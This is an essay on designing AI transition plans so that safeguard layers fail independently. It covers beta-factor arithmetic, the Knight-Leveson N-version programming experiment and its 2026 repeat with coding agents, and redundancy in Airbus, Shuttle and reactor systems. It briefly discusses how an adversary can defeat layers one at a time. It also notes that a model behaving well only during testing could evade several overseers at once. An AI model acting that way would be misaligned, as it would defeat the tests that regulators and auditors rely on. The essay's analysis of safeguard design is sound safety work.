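# Designing AI transition strategies so that safeguards fail independently

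## Safeguard layers and why they fail together

A transition plan is a published proposal for how a society, government or company should get through the arrival of AI far more capable than people. These plans usually combine several protections, such as safety training for the AI, tests by outside auditors, laws, liability for damage and agreements between states. Each is a safeguard layer, a protection meant to prevent or limit harm when others have failed. Using several layers because no single one is reliable enough is called defense in depth. The strategy began in military planning, and engineers now use it for nuclear reactors, chemical plants and aircraft.

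The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks and ways to manage them, gives a small example of stacked safeguards. According to a summary in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a developer first trains the model to refuse harmful requests. After release, filters check the model's inputs and outputs, while watermarks and provenance tags help investigators trace incidents. The stack also extends beyond the developer's own measures to societal resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand harm and recover. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes the report's reason for stacking safeguards: "if one safeguard fails, other safeguards may still prevent harm".

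The same company usually trains the model, writes the filters and runs the tracking. If that company cuts its safety budget or badly misjudges what its model can do, all three layers can weaken at the same time. This is a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail from a shared cause.

The Swiss cheese model, the standard picture of defense in depth, tends to hide the risk that safeguards will fail together. The psychologist James Reason developed it with direct influence from John Wreathall (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*). Each barrier against an accident is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes. In the version that *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes, the holes open and close at random, and harm gets through only when they all line up by chance.

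Hospital safeguards can fail together because hurry can weaken several of them at once. AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's website on patient safety, describes how this can happen with the checks before an operation. A hurried technologist may mislabel an X-ray or hang it backwards, and a hurried surgeon may not notice. Staff may also rush or skip marking the right spot on the patient's body. According to the site, safeguards in health care fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

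### The arithmetic

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) fairly complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". In the calculation behind layering, layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ. If the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all n of them with probability m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. Independence requires that learning one layer has failed does not change the probability that another has failed.

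In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compare independent failures with perfectly correlated ones. A single safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection.

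Real safeguards fall somewhere between full independence and complete dependence. Reliability engineers most often represent this with the beta-factor model, which Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, explain using a single extra parameter. The model splits each item's failure rate λ into an independent part λᵢ and a part λc that comes from a shared cause, so that λ = λᵢ + λc. The beta factor, β = λc / λ, is the fraction of an item's failures that come from the shared cause. In this model, the shared cause makes every item fail at once.

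The same split works for probabilities. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time, with β at 10%. The shared cause makes all three fail together in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. Each layer also fails on its own in another 9% of cases, and these separate failures coincide in 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%, of cases. Joint failure therefore happens about 1.07% of the time, compared with the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three failure rates.

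| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | Joint failure if independent | If 1% of failures are shared | If 10% are shared | If all are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 10% |

When layers share a tenth of their failures, adding a fourth layer reduces joint failure from 1.07% to 1.01%, and no number of further layers can bring it below 1%. Ten mediocre layers therefore fail together about as often as Dung and Mai's single 1% technique fails alone. Halving the shared fraction to 5% brings joint failure for three layers down to about 0.59%. Such a change is called decorrelation, and it makes joint failure less likely without necessarily improving any one layer. After the second or third layer, decorrelation is usually more worthwhile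 than adding another layer.

Any value of β for AI safeguards is a guess. The industrial standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a safety action, so the 10% in the example is at the top of the range for engineered hardware. Expecting a value below 10% for companies, agencies and trained models that all watch the same technology would be optimistic. Measurement will not settle the value soon. Rausand points out that shared-cause failures are so rare that statistically significant results are hard to get even in industry, and a society would want very few failures of advanced AI from which to collect data.

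The model is also crude. It assumes identical items and allows a shared cause to disable either one item or all of them, never two out of three. It also holds the total failure rate fixed, so any reduction in β appears as extra independent failures. Failures with a shared cause need not happen at the same time. In one of Rausand's examples, damp air in a production room makes every gas detector there more likely to fail, but the detectors may fail at quite different times. Similarly, a slow loss of money or political interest could weaken the safeguards in a transition plan over several years.

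A different objection is that it may be wrong to model safeguard failures as random. The forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim for the weakest spot in each. Against three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten, an attacker who tries at random needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer caught the last attempt, and can solve the layers one at a time, needs about ten attempts per layer, or thirty in all. The post concludes that one highly secure layer can be preferable in such cases, though this holds only where someone can build such a layer. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique can reach the level of safety required for catastrophic AI risks. If they are right, the remaining choice is between stacks of safeguards that differ in how much an attacker can learn from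 them.

### Number, diversity and independence

People who praise a plan as "multi-layered" may have any of three properties in mind. One is the number of layers. When the research group Rethink Priorities began a project on defense in depth for AI, it asked readers for "a very long list" of possible layers, from background checks on staff to protection against supply-chain attacks. Such a list is a sensible way to gather ideas, but it doesn't show how many of the layers would keep working through the same crisis.

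Safeguard layers are diverse when people deliberately build, staff, fund or govern them differently. They are independent when the failure of one layer makes the failure of another no more likely. Designers can require diversity, but it does not guarantee that the layers will fail independently.

In an example from Rausand's slides, two sensors measure the pressure in a vessel through the same tap. If solids plug the tap, both sensors fail. Buying the second sensor from another manufacturer would add diversity but wouldn't prevent this failure, because the sensors would still share the tap. A second tap would help even if the sensors were identical, though a technician could still miscalibrate both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a famous case in software, in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures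 had been independent. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that AI alignment methods also share many weaknesses.

Engineers split the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed with it. In the sensor example, the solids are the root cause and the common tap is the coupling factor. The distinction is useful for AI because planners often can't prevent the root cause, which might be a sudden jump in what AI can do, a recession or a change of government. But they can arrange the safeguards so that fewer of them share a coupling factor.

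### Layers in parallel and layers in series

All the arithmetic so far was for layers in parallel, where each can stop the harm alone. Many safeguards that look like separate layers are really in series, where one works only if another does. Suppose a company must test a model for dangerous abilities, report a bad result to a regulator, and then obey the regulator's order to halt. A plan could list testing, reporting and enforcement as three safeguards, but if the test misses the danger, the company has nothing to report, and without a report the regulator has no reason to act. If each step fails 10% of the time, independently, the chain works in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73% of cases, and fails in 27%. Three such layers in parallel would fail in 0.1%. Each step added to a chain makes the chain more likely to fail, and a plan's table of contents doesn't show whether its safeguards are in series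 or in parallel.

A plan can have the same weakness when each layer protects against a different threat. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* proposes a "Swiss cheese" strategy that includes separate defenses for computer networks, biological threats and physical infrastructure. The paper acknowledges that a decisive loss in any one of these domains could break the whole framework. A strong cyber defense can't make up for a weak biological one, so this part of the plan works only if every defense holds.

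Parallel layers increase the risk of a false trip, in which a safeguard acts when there is no danger. If any of three regulators can halt a project alone, and each would do so wrongly 1% of the time, a wrongful halt occurs in about 3% of cases. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates wrongful halts if their errors are independent, but it also puts the regulators in series, so a dangerous project can continue if any one of them fails to act.

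### Seven questions to ask of a plan

Rausand treats looking for coupling factors as looking for similarities in design, software, staff, procedures or location. IEC 61508 turns this search into a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions, whose scores add up to an estimate of β for a particular plant. Transition plans are too varied and vague to score, but shorter questions of the same kind can sort them.

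1. **Do the authors recognize that one cause could defeat several safeguards?** If they do not, any independence in the plan is an accident.
2. **Do the safeguards sit in more than one jurisdiction?** Otherwise one election, statute or court ruling can remove them together.
3. **Do different types of institution run them?** A regulator, a court, an insurer and a newspaper answer to different people and fear different things.
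4. **Does the money come from different funders?** An auditor and a research institute that both live on one AI company's payments have a common reason to go easy on it.
5. **Do the safeguards use different technical approaches?** Two monitors built on the same model are likely to miss the same things.
6. **Does the plan use automatic triggers?** A pre-committed trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated action when a stated measurement crosses a threshold. Without one, every safeguard may wait on a fresh decision by the same few officials, on a day when they are under the greatest pressure to delay.
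7. **Do the safeguards have separate staff and infrastructure?** Alarms, cameras and digital locks on a single power supply all go out with it, and a shared data center or a small pool of experts can play the same part.

Only the opening question concerns independence itself. A yes to any of the others is evidence that the safeguards differ, but the difference may not prevent a shared failure, as with the second manufacturer's sensor on the plugged tap. Being able to answer yes to most of the questions also adds to the safety tax, which is the performance, money or time that a developer or a society gives up to make AI safer. Separate staff and separate technical approaches, for example, mean paying twice for similar work. Unwillingness to accept that tax can also make safeguards fail together, since a company that is falling behind its rivals has reason to spend less on all of them.

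## The Knight-Leveson experiment and its repeat with AI coding agents

A second copy of a program does not protect against a mistake in the code, because the copy contains the same mistake. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming as a remedy. N teams separately write their own versions of a program from the same specification, the document that sets out what the program must do. The versions run in parallel on the same input, and a component called a voter outputs the majority answer. With three versions, a mistake in one does not affect the output as long as the other two handle that input correctly.

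If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together on only one input in a million. Supporters also hoped to save money, because voting would make up for less careful work on each version. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a suggestion to order programs by mail from hobbyists. Both benefits depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, was the first large one designed to test that assumption.

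### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The task came from an aerospace company and was a simple part of a missile defense system. The program reads simulated radar echoes as points on a plane and checks them against fifteen conditions, mostly geometric. One condition depends on whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program then decides whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions only by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. The average student spent about 48 hours on the program, more than half of it on debugging and testing.

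To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. The 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. For each input, a program had to produce 241 results, and it failed if any differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Knight and Leveson estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

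Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on the experiment and its later repeat. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

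Contact between the students is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because programs from both universities, 3,000 miles apart, had them in common. Knight and Leveson found instead that programmers made mistakes on the same parts of the task. Four compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Another part of the task involved three points on a straight line, which can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer allowed for only one of these. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the surrounding code differed. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

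Majority voting still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the same data to calculate how every possible trio of versions would have performed under majority voting. Single versions failed on average 698 times in a million and trios 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If versions with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, trios would have failed about once in a million, so the shared faults removed most of the improvement expected from independence.

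### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not really tested the method. Avizienis wrote that it had only measured the quality of a "casual programming process" and of "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson answered publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

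Knight and Leveson had the better of the argument about the quality of the programs. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. The critics also called 200 acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already done their own testing, and that the acceptance tests only determined which programs could enter the experiment. They also cited a later study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. That is plausible if testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

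The UCLA group cited its own experiment, in which six teams wrote the same program in six languages and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because majority voting breaks down when several versions fail on the same input, and faults that look unrelated can cause that. They found no test of independence in the UCLA group's papers. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms and so gave the teams little room to differ, whereas their own six-page specification let the programmers choose the algorithms.

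A later experiment led by NASA confirmed the main finding. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to the UCLA group's, and one of the critics took part. The failures again were not independent. The objection that the programs were small and written by students is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson's programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and the two researchers accepted that their results apply only to small pieces of a large system. But experience did not obviously prevent shared mistakes. The student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

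### Why separate work does not give independent failures

A year before the experiment was published in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why we should expect results like this. Their central quantity is θ(x), the difficulty of an input x, defined as the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on x. If 30% of the programmers who might have done the job would have written a program that fails on x, then θ(x) = 0.3.

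Pick one version and one input at random. The version fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty over all inputs. Now hold the input fixed and pick two versions separately. Both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)², so on any one input the versions really are independent. To find how often both fail on a random input, average this over all inputs, which gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore:

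P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never meet. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail too.

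Suppose that half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 2% of inputs, and none fail on the other 98%. An average version then fails on 1% of inputs. Two versions picked at random both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% of all inputs. This is fifty times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. The formula also gives 0.5%, as the sum of the squared average (0.01%) and the variance (0.49%).

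The benefit of extra versions depends on how the system combines their answers. Majority voting works only if most versions are right, whereas some safety systems need only one version to detect the danger.

| Versions | One correct version is enough: independent failures | One correct version is enough: 2% hard inputs | Majority vote: independent failures | Majority vote: 2% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
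| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.25% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.06% | 0.001% | 1% |

With majority voting, the extra versions don't reduce failures in this example, because on a hard input each version is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input, voting would increase failures. A single version would fail on 1.2% of all inputs and a trio on 1.3%, and adding more versions would push the rate toward 2%. Where one correct version is enough, each added version halves the joint failures. That is a larger gain than in the beta-factor model, where a shared cause always disables every version, but far smaller than the gain under independence.

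Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, saw a possible way out. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that all the versions come from the same pool of programmers working in the same way. Littlewood and Miller let a manager force the teams to use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing, so that each method has its own difficulty function. For one version made by method A and another made by method B:

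P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In that case, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example, suppose method B also has trouble with 2% of inputs, but a completely different 2%. The two versions then never fail together. If half of the hard inputs are the same for both methods, joint failure falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. That reduction is well worth having, but 0.25% is still 25 times the rate expected under independence, so the two methods must share almost none of their hard inputs for joint failure to get close to that rate.

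Nobody has shown that a real project can achieve this on purpose. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the covariance was positive in the Knight-Leveson data. It was negative in a second data set, from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they call that case "rather contrived". They also warn that if method B is worse than method A, it may fail on A's hard inputs so often that two versions made by A would be the better pair. With two-out-of-three voting, forced differences can increase the failure rate.

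### The same task for coding agents

AI coding agents can now write and test extra versions of a program with little human help. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models. Each model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed a 200-case entrance test like the original one. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

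| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | 115.36 |
| Mean failures per single version | 698 | 387.44 |
| Mean failures per voting trio | 37 | 130.99 |

On average, the agents' programs were more reliable than the students' when run alone but less reliable when run in trios. Voting made the students' programs 19 times more reliable but the agents' programs only three times more reliable. Ron and colleagues still call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, and they point out that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

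The published counts imply, however, that voting barely reduced the risk from a shared fault. They are consistent only if 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. A trio with at least two of those 18 gives the wrong answer on all 419, and 31% of trios include at least two. A single version picked at random has a 37.5% chance of having the fault. The shared fault accounts for about 157 of the 387 failures in an average single version and practically all of the 131 in an average trio. Voting therefore removed nearly every unshared failure, most of which came from one very bad version, but only a sixth of the shared ones.

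Mixing suppliers did not help much either. Among pairs of failing versions, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs when both came from the same agent system, compared with 55% when they came from different systems. Changing the programming language also did not break up the clusters.

Ron and colleagues traced the main shared fault to two of the fifteen conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, for instance, the circle through them is much larger than it needs to be to contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one is a mistake in geometry, like the students' mistakes forty years earlier. The specification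 was ambiguous for two other conditions, which concern angles, but that ambiguity affected far fewer programs.

One task with one dominant fault is weak evidence for conclusions about AI-written software in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. The study excluded problems that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed, as well as programs that could not pass three basic tests. About 66% of the remaining pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allows, the share was 72%.

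The average program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have added if the failures had been independent. Trios achieved 43% of that gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from one model, the figure fell to 27%. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts made almost no difference. Which models were combined mattered more. The two models whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain in trios and 69% in groups of five.

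Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same wrong idea about how to solve it. Different failure patterns are therefore weak evidence of different causes. The twelve models did not include the largest of their time, and the failures of the stronger ones overlapped less with those of other models. A combination of today's best models might do better, though programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

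The best pair of models in the study solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. This revives an old argument about whether to spend money on several versions of a program or on one good one. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions would beat a single excellent one. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the 1986 data by removing the worst versions one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The advantage of three versions over one fell from 19-fold to 7-fold and later rose as high as 92-fold. In the NASA data it varied between 2-fold and 64-fold, and tended to shrink as the versions improved. So three versions usually beat one of the same quality, but nobody can say in advance by how much, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

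### From programs to institutions

AI safeguards resemble these programs in that some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose a regulator, an auditor and an insurer each assess an AI model without talking to each other. A model that behaves well only during testing could still get past all three, because anyone who relies on tests will find it hard to judge. If all three use the same published standard, it plays the role of the programs' shared specification, and they are likely to miss any danger it leaves out, even if they work separately.

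Littlewood and Miller's result suggests choosing safeguards so that one easily catches what another tends to miss. An employee who watched the model being trained may already know about a problem that an outside tester would struggle to find. How the safeguards are combined also matters. If a case fools half of all regulators, three regulators who decide by majority are no more likely to catch it than one. If any of the three can halt a project alone, all three miss the case only one time in eight, but projects are also halted needlessly more often.

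The comparison understates the risk that institutional safeguards fail together, because the programs faced random inputs, while safeguards may face an adversary who looks for their weak spots. In the example with 2% hard inputs, two versions fail together on 0.5% of random inputs but on 25% of the hard ones, so an adversary who can recognize hard inputs succeeds fifty times as often as one who picks inputs at random. Institutions can also gain from a wrong answer, as when an auditor needs to keep a client, whereas none of the 27 students stood to gain from one.

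Institutions could do better than programs in other ways because, unlike versions of a program, they can warn each other. A newspaper story can prompt a regulator to re-examine a case, and a court case can bring out documents that an auditor never saw. Such contact would have ruined the 1986 experiment, but it can be useful between safeguards. It can also do harm, for example when a regulator accepts an auditor's report without checking it. Separating safeguards is therefore not worth pursuing for its own sake.

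The experiment's measurements are the hardest part to apply to AI safeguards. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions, a million trials and a reference program that supplied the right answers. A country has only a few regulators, serious AI accidents are rare, and people may disagree afterward about whether a safeguard failed. Even for software, Littlewood and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could estimate the difficulty function for a new project. Knight and Leveson's advice does not require such an estimate. They noted that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their designs differ.

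## Deliberately different backups in aircraft, the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

The designers of the Airbus A320 took much the same approach that Knight and Leveson recommended. The A320, which entered service in 1988, is fly-by-wire, meaning that computers sit between the pilot's stick and the movable surfaces that steer the aircraft. If every computer failed, the pilots would have only a mechanical linkage to the rudder and the horizontal tail. According to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a 2006 paper by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, regulators want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

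### Two kinds of computer on one aircraft

The A320 has five main flight-control computers, and any one of them can keep it flying safely. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) explains that Airbus used two types of computer because one design mistake could make five identical ones fail. Thomson-CSF built two of the computers around a Motorola processor. SFENA and Aerospatiale built the other three around an Intel processor, with a different team and a different specification. Inside each computer, one channel sends commands and another checks them. The two channels run different software, so Airbus paid for four software packages instead of one. If the channels disagree, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

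The separate specifications matter most, because the programmers in the 1986 experiment all worked from a single specification. Airbus could write two because its backup doesn't have to do everything the main system does. The simpler type of computer leaves out features such as automatic protection against stalling, and Traverse and colleagues consider it more robust for that reason. The pilots lose those features if it takes over.

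Airbus also separated the equipment physically. The computers sit in three places. Some cables run under the floor, others overhead and others through the cargo compartment, so debris from a bursting engine is unlikely to cut them all.

By 2006, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours, and Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which the second type of computer was needed. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the heat shut down both Thomson-CSF computers, because one batch contained a component that could not tolerate the full specified temperature range. On an A340, an odd failure in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Both were hardware faults, so they are good evidence for buying different hardware but don't show whether the extra software was worth its cost.

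Airbus has had to work to keep the two types of computer different. As electronics suppliers became fewer, two teams choosing components separately became more likely to pick the same ones, so Airbus now has the teams decide together to pick different ones. In this case, more contact between teams produces more diversity. The two types also no longer come from different manufacturers. In *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers*, Yeh (2016), a Boeing engineer, notes that both of the A320's original suppliers are now part of Thales, and that Airbus makes both types for its later models. If two auditing firms merged, a transition plan that relied on them being separate could lose one of its safeguards in the same way.

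### Boeing's three teams

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three main flight computers with three processing lanes each. *Boeing B-777*, by the Boeing engineer Bartley (2001), describes how each computer compares its own command with those of the other two and passes on the middle value. Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, but probably means only that they do the same job. Palin, who posted to an online discussion group from an address at the supplier GEC-Marconi, wrote that three different compilers translated one program, written in the language Ada, into machine instructions for three different processors. Those differences protect against a faulty processor or compiler, but a mistake in the Ada program itself would affect all nine lanes.

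Boeing's supplier had begun with three teams, reportedly working in Ada, C and PL/M. Ward (1996), in *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, passes on *Byte* magazine's explanation that the C and PL/M projects stopped after 18 months and their programmers became testers on the Ada version because experts needed to work together. Ward did not believe this, and Bartley's detailed account of the 777's fault tolerance doesn't mention the teams, so the reason remains second-hand.

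Boeing gave up protection against a shared programming mistake in the hope of making fewer mistakes, and its reasoning is at least plausible. Programmers constantly need to ask what a specification means. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that each team in the NASA experiment with 20 programs asked an average of 150 questions. If the few people who understand an aircraft's controls have to work in separate groups, they can't correct one another's misunderstandings, and all three programs may be worse for it.

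### The Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle's four main computers ran the same flight software from IBM, so one mistake in it could have disabled all four. NASA paid Rockwell to write a separate, smaller backup program, which ran on a fifth computer. The crew could switch to it during launch or landing. To be ready at any moment, the backup had to follow the main computers' exchanges with the Shuttle's sensors, so it had to stay synchronized with those computers.

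On April 10, 1981, about twenty minutes before the Shuttle's first launch, the backup failed to synchronize with the main computers. NASA called off the attempt and launched two days later. Jack Garman, a NASA software engineer, explained the cause in an article that October. Each time the first of the main computers started up, there was a 1-in-67 chance that its timing would be slightly wrong for some of the data. The four main computers still agreed with one another because they shared the error. That data reached the backup at the wrong time, so the backup ignored it. Restarting the main computers solved the problem.

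The mistake was in the main software, but it stopped the launch only because the backup had to stay synchronized with that software. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault, since an engineer who started the system fifty times would have had a 47% chance of never seeing it. No crew had to switch to the backup in 135 missions, and its one conspicuous effect was a false trip, though that doesn't mean the backup was a waste.

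Programs that have to agree can cause problems even when all of them are correct. In Bishop's example, a railway control system can safely stop either of two trains and let the other pass. If two correct programs choose different trains, combining their outputs could be dangerous. Engineers avoid this by making the programs compare results at set points, but each comparison limits how different the programs can be.

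### Reactor protection

Reactor designers have an easier task than aircraft designers because shutting down a reactor is usually safe, whereas an aircraft can't stop in midair. The Canadian CANDU reactor has two different protection computers, and each triggers its own shutdown mechanism. One mechanism drops neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. The computers don't vote, so their outputs don't need to match and their timing doesn't need to be synchronized.

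Designers also use different measurements to detect the same danger. If a cooling pump stops, the flow of coolant falls and its temperature rises. A system that monitors both can detect the problem even if engineers have misjudged how the flow meter behaves. Bishop prefers this kind of diversity to extra versions of one program, because all the versions can implement the same wrong requirement correctly.

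Physical separation matters as much in a nuclear plant as on an aircraft. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire in the cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up.

A second system can also reduce how much engineers must prove about the first. Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, has a main protection system that runs on software and a secondary one that doesn't. The main system originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues report that regulators later accepted one in 1,000, after an analysis found that the overall risk would still be tolerable. Engineers need about a tenth as many failure-free tests to show that the system meets the weaker target.

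In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy in 1993 on software mistakes that could disable every copy of a digital safety system. Applicants had to assume that such a failure would happen. If it could disable a safety function, they needed a different means of performing that function or an adequate substitute. Utilities complained that this discouraged them from replacing old analog equipment, and in 2023 the Commission made the policy more flexible. Applicants must still look for these common-cause failures, but they may now use risk analysis and propose remedies other than diversity. They need a stronger justification where a failure would add more to the plant's risk. The control room normally still needs displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to disable, though applicants can propose an equally safe alternative.

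The new policy is sensible in principle, because the purpose of diversity was always to prevent joint failure. But it relies more on the applicant's own estimate of a risk for which there is little data. AI companies that propose their own safety measures would have the same freedom and even less data.

### How many alarms should it take?

A reactor usually has several channels that measure the same quantity, and designers must decide how many have to signal danger before the reactor shuts down. Suppose there are three channels, each of which misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of months. The table compares three shutdown rules, first with independent errors and then with a tenth of the errors shared by all three channels, as in the beta-factor model.

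| Channels needed for a shutdown | Missed dangers, independent | False trips, independent | Missed dangers, 10% shared | False trips, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.10% | 2.78% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 2.78% | 0.10% |

When errors are independent, the one-of-three rule misses about 1/300 as many dangers as the two-of-three rule. If a tenth of errors are shared, it misses only a fifth fewer, yet still causes more than twenty times as many false trips. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for two-of-three, which already has a practical advantage because one broken channel can neither force a shutdown nor prevent one. But one-of-three is still much safer in hard cases that each channel gets wrong half the time, as with the three regulators in the previous section.

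The rarer danger is, the more false trips a cautious rule causes for each extra danger it catches. If danger arises in one month in a thousand and errors are independent, the one-of-three rule catches one more danger than two-of-three for about every 99,000 additional false trips. No power company would accept that, since a needless shutdown costs money and stresses equipment. The tradeoff could look better if a missed danger meant an irreversible AI catastrophe, but people who have sat through dozens of needless halts are likely to start ignoring the alarm or switch it off.

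Where shutting down is safe, two programs can be better than three. Bishop considers programs that each have a 90% chance of containing no faults, and pessimistically assumes that all faulty programs fail in the same way. A trio that decides by majority is then safe 97% of the time, while a pair that shuts the plant down whenever its programs disagree is safe 99% of the time and needs one fewer program.

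Alarm settings involve a similar trade-off. On the A320, a computer disconnects only if its two channels differ by more than a set amount for long enough. Briere and colleagues write that these limits must be wide enough to avoid unwanted disconnections but tight enough that the aircraft can tolerate any error that doesn't trigger one. Stock exchanges face the same trade-off in setting automatic trading halts.

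### When more guards mean less security

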